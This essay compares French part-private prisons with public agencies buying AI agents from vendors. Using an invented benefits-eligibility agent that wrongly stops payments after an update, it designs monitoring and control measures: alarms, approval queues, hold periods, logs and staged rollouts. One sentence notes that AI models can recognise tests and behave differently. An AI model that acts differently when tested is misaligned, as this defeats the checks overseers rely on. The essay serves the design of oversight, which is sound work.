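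In November, Albanese's government announced a regulator with the power to penalise AI companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. According to ABC News, companies would also have to report "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct that conflicts with what a model's developers intended. The government has not yet said how large the penalties will be.

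The size of the penalty for concealing an incident will matter, because a company that reports one gives the government evidence against itself. Suppose an honest report costs the company €1 million in fines, repairs and lost business, and the government would discover only one in five incidents on its own. A company that thinks only about money will report an incident only if being caught concealing it would cost more than €5 million. The government can lower that figure by going easier on companies that report promptly, or by getting better at finding incidents. France's 1989 contracts imposed a duty to report but no penalty for breaching it.

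A reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days during which OpenAI knew about the breach and the government did not, but not the weeks before, when OpenAI had not yet found the incident in its own records. To shorten those weeks, the law would have to require companies to monitor their agents as they work, or at least to review the logs much sooner.

The government was responsible for the last nine days, which officials could cut by giving companies a contact who is always on duty and knows whom to call. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, raised the larger problem of who will test the models and investigate incidents. "Where are those people in the plan?" its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked in the Information Age report. Under the government's plan, the AI Safety Institute will assess the models.

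## Has mixed management saved money or improved prisons?

Controllers, tenders and the contractor's profit all cost money, so delegation is worthwhile only if it makes prisons cheaper or better. The prison administration planned from the start to find out whether it did, but more than 35 years after the first part-private prisons opened, nobody can say with confidence.

### The comparison France abandoned

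The state itself ran four of the prisons from Chalandon's programme, at Laon, Saint-Quentin-Fallavier, Châteauroux and Arles. They were as new as the 21 part-private ones, so they were a fairer benchmark than the older public prisons.

According to the Cour des comptes, the administration made this comparison a goal in 1990 but never had the figures for it. Its accounts did not divide spending by function, so staff had to rework the four prisons' expenditure by hand. In a trial that began in 1995, the two forms of management cost about the same overall, but mixed management cost about 10% more per day of detention in prisons of equal capacity. In 1996 the administration stopped treating the comparison as a priority and abandoned the study.

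The experiment would have been weak in any case. Arles is a high-security prison, and none of the part-private prisons was one at the time, so only three prisons could be compared with the 21 part-private ones. With so few, one bad director or the closure of a local factory could change the result. But the government could still have learned something by following the three for fifteen years. Instead, the Court concluded, it chose mixed management for all its new prisons without basing the decision on either cost or measured performance.

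### What a day of detention costs

In the early 2000s the administration calculated that a day of detention cost €61.03 under mixed management and €63.54 under public management, a saving of 4%. It reached this result by charging the whole cost of its regional offices and probation services to the public prisons, although these offices and services also served the mixed ones.

The Cour des comptes left those costs out and compared the mixed prisons with the public prisons at Laon, Saint-Quentin-Fallavier and Châteauroux. On this basis, mixed management cost 33% more in 2000 (€60.17 against €45.12), 8% more in 2002 and 16% more in 2003. The firms' contracts included health care until 2001, which may explain some of the drop after 2000. Compared with a wider group of public prisons, mixed management cost 51% more in 2000. The results ranged from a small saving to a large extra cost, depending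 on which expenses and which public prisons the accountants included.

The Court did not conclude that the firms were inefficient. A firm's price covers pensions, taxes, depreciation and profit, while a public prison's budget excludes much of the equivalent cost. Some of the taxes return to the state. The contracts also demanded more than public prisons provided, so part of the extra money presumably bought better services. The administration could not tell how much of the gap came from each cause.

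Overcrowding also made the public prisons look cheap. Under the contracts, the firms' fees rose once a prison passed a set occupancy, usually 120%, so until 2003 the administration kept the mixed prisons below that level while many public ones filled far beyond it. Suppose a prison spends €18 million a year on staff and upkeep, and €15 a day on each prisoner's food and other needs. With 500 prisoners it costs about €114 per prisoner per day. With 700 it costs about €85, even though its management is no better.

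The finance ministry's inspectors tried again to compare costs in *Les modalités de partenariat entre l'administration pénitentiaire et le secteur privé* (Blanc, Daude and colleagues, 2009). They found that delegated management cost less per day than public management in 2007 but more in 2008. They considered this a fairly good result for the firms, whose costs included taxes and profit. But the software that tracked public prisons' spending had not worked in 2006 and became reliable only in 2008, so the inspectors declined to say which was cheaper.

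In December 2013 Coronado, in *Question écrite n° 44284*, asked the justice minister what a day of detention cost under each form of management. The reply came in July 2016, with figures for 2014. The average was €92.20 under ordinary delegated management and €101.45 under public management. It was €127.59 under the early partnerships, in which the state leases a prison with an option to buy it, and €158.27 under later public-private partnerships. (The text of the reply describes public management as the cheaper of the first two, but the ministry's own table contradicts it.)

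| Type of prison | Public | Ordinary delegated | Lease-purchase | Public-private partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remand prisons | €91.76 | €77.72 | €125.77 | €155.82 |
| Detention centres, for sentenced prisoners | €116.20 | €98.03 | €156.05 | – |
| Prisons that combine several types | €100.02 | €98.44 | €123.65 | €159.56 |
| High-security prisons | €183.21 | €315.34 | – | – |
| Average | €101.45 | €92.20 | €127.59 | €158.27 |

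Averages like these depend heavily on the mix of prisons. Suppose a day costs €90 in a remand prison and €180 in a high-security one, whoever runs it. If high-security prisons account for 12% of detention days under public management and 2% under delegated management, the averages are €100.80 and €91.80. Delegated management looks €9 a day cheaper, almost the real gap, even though it has saved nothing.

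When prisons of the same type are compared, the real cost difference varies widely from type to type. Delegated management was about 15% cheaper in remand prisons and 16% cheaper in detention centres, but less than 2% cheaper in combined prisons. It cost far more in high-security prisons, perhaps because so few were delegated that one half-empty prison could raise the average.

The gap in remand prisons is the best evidence in the table for a saving, but the firms are unlikely to have produced all of it. In 2003, payments to firms made up 44% of the cost of the mixed prisons, and most of the rest went on public staff. If that share still held in 2014, the firms would have had to do their work for about 29% less than the state to create the whole gap. The ministry advised caution because public prisons occupied much older buildings, which probably cost more to heat and repair. Crowding may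 also have differed. A fair test would compare the delegated remand prisons with publicly run ones that were as new and as full, and the administration had roughly that comparison in the 1990s.

### The price of partnerships

In 2014, partnerships cost on average 72% more than ordinary delegated management, largely because their figures include construction and interest, which the other figures leave out. Some of the newest prisons were also still filling up. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how well the firms ran the prisons.

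*Évaluation des contrats et marchés de partenariat* (Taillardat, Waquet-Airy and colleagues, 2025), another evaluation by the finance inspectorate, provides better evidence. It compares La Santé prison in Paris, renovated under a partnership, with a lease-purchase prison in Lyon and one near Mulhouse that the state commissioned and paid for directly. It also uses data on other prisons. Day-to-day operation cost 7% more in partnerships than the average for delegated management. The food was worse, but maintenance was slightly better.

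Private finance can make an investment up to 10% more expensive than direct public funding. In the prisons the inspectors studied, the partners kept to their construction budgets well enough to offset the extra cost. The inspectors warned against generalising from so few projects, and La Santé was an unusually difficult renovation. It is too early to know what condition the partnership prisons will be in when the contracts end.

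Some of the earlier case for partnerships rested on calculations that favoured them, which the Cour des comptes examined in *Les partenariats public-privé pénitentiaires* (2011), a report prepared by Léna, Delaporte and Duruflé. Before choosing a partnership, officials had to compare its estimated cost with that of the ordinary public alternative. They credited the partnership with a "socio-economic advantage" and charged the cost of risk only to the public alternative. The auditors found that prisons cost more to build under partnerships than under contracts in which the state pays a firm to design and construct them, and that public management could be cheaper than private for comparable services.

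They recommended that the administration finish its cost accounting and include new comparison prisons in its next building programme, twenty years after it set up the first four. The accounting has improved since then. According to Taillardat and colleagues, the administration now collects the full cost of a day of detention at each prison every year, by type of prison and form of management.

### Whether the services got better

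In 2006 everyone the Cour des comptes consulted agreed that the firms maintained prisons well. The firms used computers to schedule preventive work and employed specialists whom public prisons could seldom afford. But in 2009 Blanc and colleagues reported that audits of the buildings, carried out for the administration by the inspection company Socotec, showed no clear advantage for delegated management. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that the firms got worse, because the 2006 finding rests on the opinions of people who worked with them, while the audits rest on engineers' inspections of the buildings.

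Catering has the best record. The inspectors found that firms provided meals of guaranteed quality at about the same cost as public kitchens, or lower, partly because they paid lower wages. But nobody checked public kitchens as regularly, so the inspectors could not tell how much better the firms' meals were. The firms also had a larger food budget, as the new contracts in 2002 allowed €3.30 a day for each prisoner, while public prisons spent €3.05.

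Health care improved more clearly while the firms provided it. Nurses and other health staff took over handing out medicines from guards, which protected prisoners' medical privacy. Public prisons later adopted similar reforms and copied the firms' preventive maintenance and use of dietitians. If public prisons improved because of the firms' example, comparing them with part-privatised prisons understates what delegation achieved.

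Another effect works in the opposite direction. The state had to pay the firms the amounts set in their contracts, so when money was short, the administration cut the budgets of public prisons. Mixed prisons could therefore look better partly because the cuts fell on public ones.

Crowding can distort measures of prison quality, such as the share of prisoners with jobs. In 2008, 14.1% of prisoners had jobs under delegated management and 11.9% under public management. Crowding alone would produce this gap if public prisons held 18% more prisoners for the same number of jobs. Blanc and colleagues pointed out this bias, and added that the firms had little influence over a market in which customers could move simple work abroad or automate it.

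The inspectors advised the state to leave prisoners' work and vocational training out of partnership contracts. A firm that signs a thirty-year contract to find work for prisoners has to charge for the risk that there won't be any, and medium-sized companies may not bid at all. The firms had been losing money on this work since at least 2007, and the inspectors feared they would make up the losses by spending less on maintenance. The Cour des comptes had seen an advantage in combining the services, because profits from catering could pay for new ideas in the workshops. A buyer who cannot see the cost of each service won't know which ones are subsidising the others.

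### Brazil, France and the United States

The most favourable evidence for part-private prisons comes from Brazil. *Organizing Prisons through Public-Private Partnerships* (Cabral and Saussier, 2013) compares Brazil with France and the United States, using official documents, earlier studies and 23 interviews in Brazil and France. Cabral and Saussier concluded that private participation had lowered costs and raised quality in Brazil, while costs and quality had both risen in France and both fallen in the United States.

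Under mixed management, firms do more in Brazil than in France. In Brazil, the state guards the outside of the prison and appoints the director, the deputy and the head of security, while the firm provides everything else, including the guards inside. In 2009 Brazil had 14 such prisons, which held about 1.5% of the country's prisoners.

Cabral and Azevedo (2008) compared two prisons in the state of Bahia with the same design and capacity (268) and similar prisoners. The public prison employed 20% more people, paid its officers 60% more and had three times the absenteeism. The outsourced prison provided ten times as much medical care. It had no escapes or escape attempts, while the public prison had 8 escapes and 25 attempts. Assaults were 15 times as frequent at the public prison. With only one prison of each type, these differences could come from a good director as easily as from the form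 of management.

*Private Operation with Public Supervision* (Cabral, Lazzarini and Azevedo, 2010), which Cabral and Saussier summarise, covered more prisons and followed them from 2001 to 2006. The outsourced prisons cost 10% less, had fewer escapes and deaths, and provided more medical appointments. The researchers gave much of the credit to the public officials inside the prisons, who could see whether the firm was cutting corners.

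Figures from the state of Paraná for 2002 to 2005 suggest a similar result but are harder to interpret. Public prisons had 27 deaths and 11 escapes, and privately operated ones had 12 deaths and one escape. The public prisons were larger, and the totals cannot be converted into rates without the number of prisons in each group. In 2003 the privately operated prisons had more deaths than the public ones, seven against five.

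Selection could explain some of the Brazilian results. If officials send calmer prisoners to the outsourced prisons, or avoid overcrowding them, those prisons will have fewer assaults whoever runs them. The operators also had a reason to keep numbers down, since their contracts let them earn more with fewer prisoners. Some paid their lawyers according to how many release orders they obtained, and one paid for assistants to help the local court work faster. This may have helped the prisoners who were released, but a nearby public prison could not do the same. With so few outsourced prisons, the firms may also have tried harder at each one to win the next contract. Cabral is an author of all three studies, so they do not independently confirm one another.

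The American evidence has similar problems. Critics say that private prisons there take healthier and more manageable prisoners, which would reduce their costs. Mississippi law requires private operators to charge at least 10% less than the state would spend on comparable prisoners, so a lower price there doesn't show that the firm is more efficient. Bayer and Pozen (2005) studied juvenile institutions in Florida and found that the for-profit ones were cheaper to run, but more of their former inmates reoffended, which cancelled the savings in the long run.

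Cabral and Saussier think public supervisors on site help explain why quality rose in Brazil and France but fell in the United States, where they knew of no such supervisors. But the private prison in Nashville did have resident government monitors. The French evidence is also thin. The cost figures come from the Cour des comptes in 2006 and have all the weaknesses the Court described. The interviews ended in 2008, when the contracts with detailed fines were only beginning.

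### What an AI purchaser should measure from the first day

A benefits office that hires a vendor to draft decisions can run a much better comparison than the French prison administration could, because it handles thousands of claims and can assign them at random. It might send nine claims in ten to the vendor's model and leave the rest to caseworkers working as before. The two groups would then be similar, on average, in everything except how the office handles them, including characteristics nobody recorded.

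Experienced staff should then review a sample from each group without knowing which claims the model drafted. The most important measure is how many people wrongly lose benefits. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of claims and the model reduces this to 4%, reviewers need about 6,700 claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large office could collect that many in about a year, but a small one would have to pool its results with other offices. Reviewers also need a separate sample of unusual claims to detect rare but serious errors.

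The office should count everything it pays for, using the same rules for both groups. If a vendor charges €3 a claim, a caseworker spends €4 worth of time checking each draft, and testing, monitoring and extra appeals add another €3, the model costs €10 a claim, compared with €9 for a caseworker without it. The office also needs to measure its costs before the launch, because afterwards it may no longer employ enough people to find out what the old way cost.

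The office should record each claim's type before anyone decides how to handle it. Otherwise staff may give the model the easy claims, and its average will improve for the same reason that a prison system looks cheap when it has few high-security prisons. The office should also record how long caseworkers spend on each draft, because rushing them lowers the cost per claim, much as overcrowding lowers the cost per prisoner.

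The comparison has to continue after launch, with a record of which version of the model drafted each decision. The caseworkers in the comparison group need a protected budget, or the office may cut their funding to pay the vendor and then conclude that the vendor does better work. The contract and the budget should cover all of this before the first claim arrives, and the software should collect the figures automatically.

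## Where the prison comparison holds for AI and where it fails

The comparison between French prisons and vendor-run AI works better for the organisations involved than for what they have to keep safe. A vendor and a public agency can disagree about safety for much the same reasons as a contractor and a prison service. But an AI model is not a prisoner or a workshop, and some of a prison's safeguards depend on walls, roll calls and lorries.

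### Two employers in one workplace

Guilbaud (2006), in *Le travail pénitentiaire*, found less conflict over security in three public prisons than in two part-private ones, but did not find that the public prisons were safer. A tentative explanation is that staff in the public prisons thought about the work in more similar ways. Most foremen in the part-private prisons came from industry and wanted above all to get the day's order out, while the guards understood orders and deadlines but put security first. A vendor that earns money on every claim and an office that must pay the right people are in a similar position, even if everyone on both sides is conscientious.

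Safety rules slow down paid work in both settings. In one of the part-private prisons, finished goods had to wait in the dispatch area for at least half a day before collection so that guards could call the roll and check that no prisoner was hiding in the boxes. An approval step delays an AI vendor's output in the same way. Staff in four of the five prisons mentioned delivery problems, but Guilbaud concluded that actual incidents were rare. A benefits office should probably expect regular complaints but few actual incidents.

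The prison comparison also holds for dependence on a few suppliers. According to *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on American food assistance, few firms can work with governments' old computer systems, so these firms face little pressure to compete on performance. The consulting firm Deloitte runs the systems that several American states use to decide who gets Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Liss and Pradhan (2024), in *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions*, report that states can wait years for the company to make repairs. AI models are probably easier to replace than these systems, since several companies sell similar ones, but an AI agent still has to work with the same old databases.

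Guilbaud also found that a prison's security level affected the organisation of work more than its form of management did. If the same is true of AI, an agent's task matters more than who runs it. An agent that can stop someone's income needs much more oversight than one that sorts the post, whoever runs them.

### A benefits agent under three arrangements

Suppose a vendor supplies an AI agent that checks whether benefit recipients still qualify. It reviews 600 claims an hour, eight hours a day, and normally finds 12 people an hour who no longer do. The vendor earns €3 a claim. These numbers are invented, but the volume is realistic. Maryland has hired Anthropic to provide an assistant for a benefits programme whose staff process more than 150,000 documents a month, according to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026). That is nearly 900 per working hour.

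The office could limit itself to inspecting the vendor, keep the live safeguards, or do everything itself with an open-weight model.

| Function | Inspection only | Public live safeguards | In-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Vendor | Vendor | Office |
| Model updates | Vendor | Vendor, with the office's consent | Office |
| System instructions | Vendor | Office | Office |
| Tool permissions | Vendor | Office | Office |
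| Live monitoring | Vendor | Office | Office |
| Human approval | Vendor's staff | Caseworkers | Caseworkers |
| Logs | Vendor, with copies for inspectors | Each side keeps its own | Office |
| Incident reporting | Vendor | Whichever side notices | Office |
| Testing | Vendor, with a monthly public audit | Office | Office |
| Power to halt | Vendor | Office can disconnect, vendor can shut down | Office |

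Under inspection only, the agent's account can stop a payment directly, and the vendor's staff approve whatever they think needs approval. Under public live safeguards, the agent can only queue a proposed stop. A caseworker must approve it, and the office's software prevents the payment from stopping until four working hours after the proposal. A careful review takes ten minutes, so two caseworkers can handle the usual 12 proposals an hour.

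### The heating grant

Parliament now introduces a one-off heating grant that does not count as income. The vendor updates the agent to account for the grant, and the new version goes live at 9 a.m. on Monday. It mistakenly treats the grant as income. The agent now finds that 42 people an hour no longer qualify, and it is wrong about 30 of them. The update passed its tests because they used claims from last year, before the grant existed.

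Changes in the law cause trouble in real systems as well. *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) reports that changes required by a new American tax and spending law are inundating state eligibility systems that already had a history of errors. In 2025 an error in Michigan's system denied coverage to Marie Noon, who was eligible, and it took months of pushback to correct. The reporting doesn't describe the system as an AI agent, but that difference may not matter to a claimant who has lost an income.

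With inspection alone, claimants whose money fails to arrive are likely to be the first to notice the error. Suppose the office needs ten working days to see a pattern in their complaints, and the vendor takes another four hours to halt the agent. By then the agent will have wrongly stopped 2,520 payments.

With public live safeguards, an alarm sounds when the agent proposes more than 24 stops in an hour, twice the usual number. Chance alone would trip it about once in nine months. The alarm sounds at ten o'clock, and the official on duty looks at a few files and disconnects the agent at half past. The queue contains 45 wrong proposals, but none has taken effect because the four-hour wait has not ended. Caseworkers still have to sort them from the 18 correct ones.

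When the system is run in-house, the engineer who hears the alarm also installed the update an hour earlier. The engineer guesses the cause, restores the old version by ten past ten and sends caseworkers the claims that mention the grant.

| | Inspection only | Public live safeguards | In-house, with the same queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices | Claimants, unless the vendor does first | Official on duty | Engineer on duty |
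| Who can halt the agent | Vendor | Office or vendor | Office |
| Working time before the halt | 84 hours | 1 hour 30 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Wrong decisions by the agent | 2,520 | 45 | 35 |
| People who lose payments | 2,520 | None | None |
| Who loses by halting | Vendor, €1,800 an hour | Vendor, €1,800 an hour; office gets a backlog | Office gets a backlog |

The alarm and the queue account for most of the difference, and a vendor could install both. If it did so and halted the agent as quickly as the official, inspection alone would protect claimants just as well. The case for public safeguards therefore depends on whether the vendor would take these steps when halting costs it money. If the repair takes two days, the vendor loses €28,800, and it may be tempted to keep the agent running while its engineers look for the fault. In an in-house office without the queue, 35 people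 would still lose their payments before the engineer restored the old version.

The benefits office saves money when a payment is wrongly stopped, an incentive with no close parallel in a prison, where an escape embarrasses the prison service. At €150 a week each, 2,520 wrongly stopped payments save the office €378,000 a week until someone corrects them. Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of the benefits cases in *Beyond Explanation* (2026), was a government programme that used automated calculations to demand repayments from many people who owed nothing. It ran for years, although no vendor's profit depended on it. The official who can halt the agent should therefore not also be responsible for meeting the office's savings target.

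### Guarding the vendor's own product

An AI vendor has more reason than a prison contractor to dispute what an overseer finds or keep it quiet, because the overseer is watching the vendor's own product and anything it finds is evidence of a fault in that product. Prison guards mostly watch prisoners, whose misconduct does not usually reflect badly on the firm that runs the catering.

Still, guards in prison workshops sometimes end up watching the firm. In one part-private prison, a foreman told prisoners that they would earn about €3 for every thousand cardboard cases they checked. At the end of the second day, they discovered that the rate was €1.50. They turned on a fellow prisoner who recorded their output, and a guard stepped in before the argument became a fight. The guard sent the prisoners back to their cells, complained to the foreman and told Guilbaud that the firm was swindling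 them. The prison's management put pressure on the firm, which then paid €3 per thousand.

The guard was able to act because the angry prisoners were all in the room. Benefit claimants are at home, and each knows only that one payment has stopped. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025) point out in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* that people affected by automated decisions often have no access to the logic behind them. Few applicants know enough law to judge an official explanation. A vendor's product will not report problems with the vendor either, so the office needs another way to find out what is going on.

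A public agency can't rely on a vendor's staff to report every problem. A foreman in one of the part-private prisons had called the guards only once, preferred to settle trouble in the workshop, and had prevented a fight without them. This may be good management, and it earned the foremen some respect from the prisoners. But if a vendor's engineer corrects a fault without reporting it, people who have already lost payments may never learn why.

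The best answer is for the office to keep its own log of the agent's actions. Using its own software also lets the office check an agent's permissions when it acts. This makes up for a weakness in procurement contracts. A contract binds the contractor, but no mechanism applies its terms to the contractor's AI agents as they act, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The same paper warns that when agents from several public bodies and a contractor work on one service, nobody may be able to trace a loss to any of them. Giving each agent a separate account would help.

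### What a gate can catch

A prison wall holds prisoners whatever they intend, but an AI system's safety depends partly on how its developer trained the model. The office can't supervise a model from the inside the way guards supervise a prison.

The benefits office can still limit what the model is able to do, and French guards do something similar when they cannot rely on prisoners' good intentions. One prison director agreed that prisoners could pack cutlery, which did not set off the metal detector at the workshop exit. The workshop guard said that guards would therefore have to count all 250 pieces in and out and search the prisoners, and that the firm's staff could not be allowed to open the room. Guards could take these precautions without knowing what any prisoner was thinking. Similarly, the benefits office can prevent the model from stopping payments without understanding why it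 misreads the heating grant.

The gate depends on how carefully caseworkers review each proposal. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that they may approve an AI system's recommendations without thinking about the case. If the office had no alarm and its two caseworkers tried to keep up with 42 proposals an hour, they would have less than three minutes for each. The paper recommends random audits, which can catch people who approve files faster than anyone could read them. An office that finds this should hire more reviewers or slow the agent down, because caseworkers told to read more carefully would still lack the time.

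A smaller fault is harder to notice. Suppose the update misjudges only people with two part-time jobs and adds three wrong proposals an hour. The total rises from 12 to 15, which doesn't set off the alarm. If the caseworkers catch 80% of the errors, about 24 people a week still lose their benefits. But they also reject about 19 wrong proposals a day, all with the same mistake. If they have to record a reason for each rejection, someone who reads the reasons that evening has a good chance of spotting the fault.

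Caseworker review also can't catch a claim that the agent loses or leaves pending for weeks, because the caseworker has no proposal to reject. In prison workshops, a guard checks at the end of each morning and afternoon that every tool is back in its cupboard. The office can similarly check each evening that every claim it sent to the agent has come back with a result.

These controls work best for an agent with one narrow task. If the office also lets the agent write letters, search the internet and run its own programs, it has many more actions to check and relies more on the vendor's training. The office can test the trained behaviour, but tests share some weaknesses with official visits. Before a justice minister visited one prison's workshops, staff cleaned them repeatedly, shut the doors between them and kept away prisoners who might complain. AI models can sometimes recognise a test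 and behave differently, so the office should mix its test cases with ordinary claims.

### Making the lorry wait

The agent finishes a claim every six seconds, while a careful review takes ten minutes. The office would need 100 caseworkers to review every claim, and with that many it might as well process the claims without the agent.

Under the French half-day rule for finished goods, the lorry waits until the guards have called the roll, which is a better solution than having the guards try to work faster. The benefits office's four-hour wait before a payment stops works the same way. If the agent is wrong, there is time for the alarm to sound and an official to respond. The wait costs very little when the agent is right, because someone who no longer qualifies keeps the money for at most a few hours longer. The agent can still work at full speed on the 98% of claims it leaves alone.

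Some decisions are too urgent for a four-hour hold. Someone with no money for food may need an emergency payment the same day, and a delay would harm the people the hold should protect. The office could let the agent approve such payments at once, up to a limit, and send every refusal straight to a caseworker. The agent would approve some payments by mistake, but that is usually easier to put right than leaving someone without food.

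Software can make a rule harder to ignore than a prison can. Guilbaud twice saw staff ignore the half-day rule, presumably because a lorry was waiting and the order was late. The office's software can require a second official's permission to skip the four-hour wait.

AI systems also change faster than prison workshops. A new kind of work in a workshop needs the director's agreement, and guards can see the new materials arrive. A vendor can replace a model overnight without changing anything staff see on screen. The office could treat each update as a new activity and give it only 5% of claims on the first day. The faulty version would then propose about 17 stops by evening, when the office expected about five. Only 12 would be wrong, compared with 240 if it handled every claim that day. The vendor would have to run two versions at once, which the contract should require from the start.

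### Who knows how to guard

When the French state kept the job of guarding prisoners in 1987, it already knew how to do the work and had thousands of guards with common training and a strong professional culture. A benefits office may never have run an AI system, and a law that puts it in charge of the live safeguards doesn't supply staff who can operate them.

However, the office knows a lot about benefits. A caseworker can see that a heating grant is not income without knowing how the model works. Much of the guarding in this example consists of recognising wrong decisions, which caseworkers have always done. The French state likewise knew how to guard prisons but had to learn how to control contractors.

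The office lacks knowledge of how models fail, and vendors may not help. *Due Process on Hold* lists vendors' trade secrets among the problems of government benefits technology. A prison guard can open a suspicious box, but an official who has doubts about a model may have to ask the vendor.

The caseworkers may also lose their own knowledge, because people who only review an agent's proposals get less practice at deciding claims, and new recruits may never get any. Rotating staff through the comparison group that works without the agent would help.

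*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that governments may have to develop their own AI systems for core functions to avoid depending on vendors. In the heating-grant example, this would let the office repair the agent in minutes instead of waiting two days for a vendor. But the office would need engineers on duty all day and would still have to choose between speed and safety. In Guilbaud's study, security limited production in public prisons too, especially in the most secure ones. An in-house manager with 4,800 claims waiting could pressure an engineer to switch the agent back on, much as a vendor could pressure an official.

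### Lessons for an AI contract

French evidence supports written security rules for routine events. Lorries with unfamiliar drivers used to wait at the gate while the workshop's managers negotiated with the prison's management. The managers learned to give the guards a list of all possible drivers in advance, with copies of their identity papers. But a company manager who had run a cutlery workshop in one prison could not run one in another, and the only explanation was "obvious security reasons". The manager wanted the prison service to write a "bible" of security so that firms would know what was allowed.

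Some of this is already in writing: a note from the Ministère de la Justice (2025) explains that workshop contracts restate who is responsible for which part of workplace safety, and add detail where necessary. We can only guess whether a complete rulebook would reduce conflict over security, since none of the five prisons that Guilbaud studied seems to have had one. For the benefits agent, the rules should at least cover who may halt it, how large a jump in proposed stops requires a halt, and what the vendor has to prove before it restarts.

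The evidence for joint teams is much weaker, so they are only a suggestion. One part-private prison had a monthly commission at which guards, social workers and the firm's staff discussed which prisoners should get jobs or training. Before that, senior guards in the cell blocks chose the workers. The firm's staff and the social workers liked the commission most, and the senior guard in the workshops also thought it was an improvement. Its members could combine what each group knew, which helped because a prisoner could behave well at work and terribly in the cells. But this was one prison, the commission did not set security rules, and the evidence comes from what its members told Guilbaud.

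A benefits office could copy this arrangement at little cost. Caseworkers and the vendor's engineers might meet every week to review the proposals that caseworkers had rejected, and also meet before each change in the law. A caseworker at such a meeting could well have asked how the new version would treat the heating grant. The office should keep the final decision.

The French experience suggests that public guards can have the authority to stop work in a private workshop without bringing production to a standstill. In all five prisons, the workshops still shipped their orders. This does not establish that public guards make a workshop safer, because France has no prisons with private guards for comparison.

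It also matters who loses money during a stoppage. When a machine broke down in a prison workshop, the prisoners lost out first, because they earned by the piece, and then the foreman, who risked missing a delivery. The benefits office could make the vendor less reluctant to stop the agent by paying it a reduced rate, say €900 an hour, whenever it stops the agent promptly and reports the reason. The French evidence doesn't test this idea. A vendor might also invent reasons to stop on slow days, so the office should limit how many stopped hours it pays for.

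The French case suggests that fines large enough to matter to firms give controllers some power, but it does not prove that they improve the firms' services. The retired controller whom Rivet interviewed preferred "a small stone that hinders the walk" to a block in the road, meaning a penalty that firms notice but can survive.

In the inspection-only version of the example, each hour that the faulty agent keeps running earns the vendor €1,800 and produces 30 wrong stops. A fine of €50 per wrong stop comes to €1,500 an hour, so a vendor that thinks only about money will leave the agent on. It will switch the agent off once the fine exceeds €60 per stop, or €120 if the office finds only half the errors.

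A vendor that is fined may try to recover the money elsewhere, as France's Inspection générale des finances feared prison contractors would. An AI vendor facing heavy fines for wrong stops could spend less on keeping logs or answering caseworkers' questions, so the office should check those services too, even if the contract sets no fine for them.
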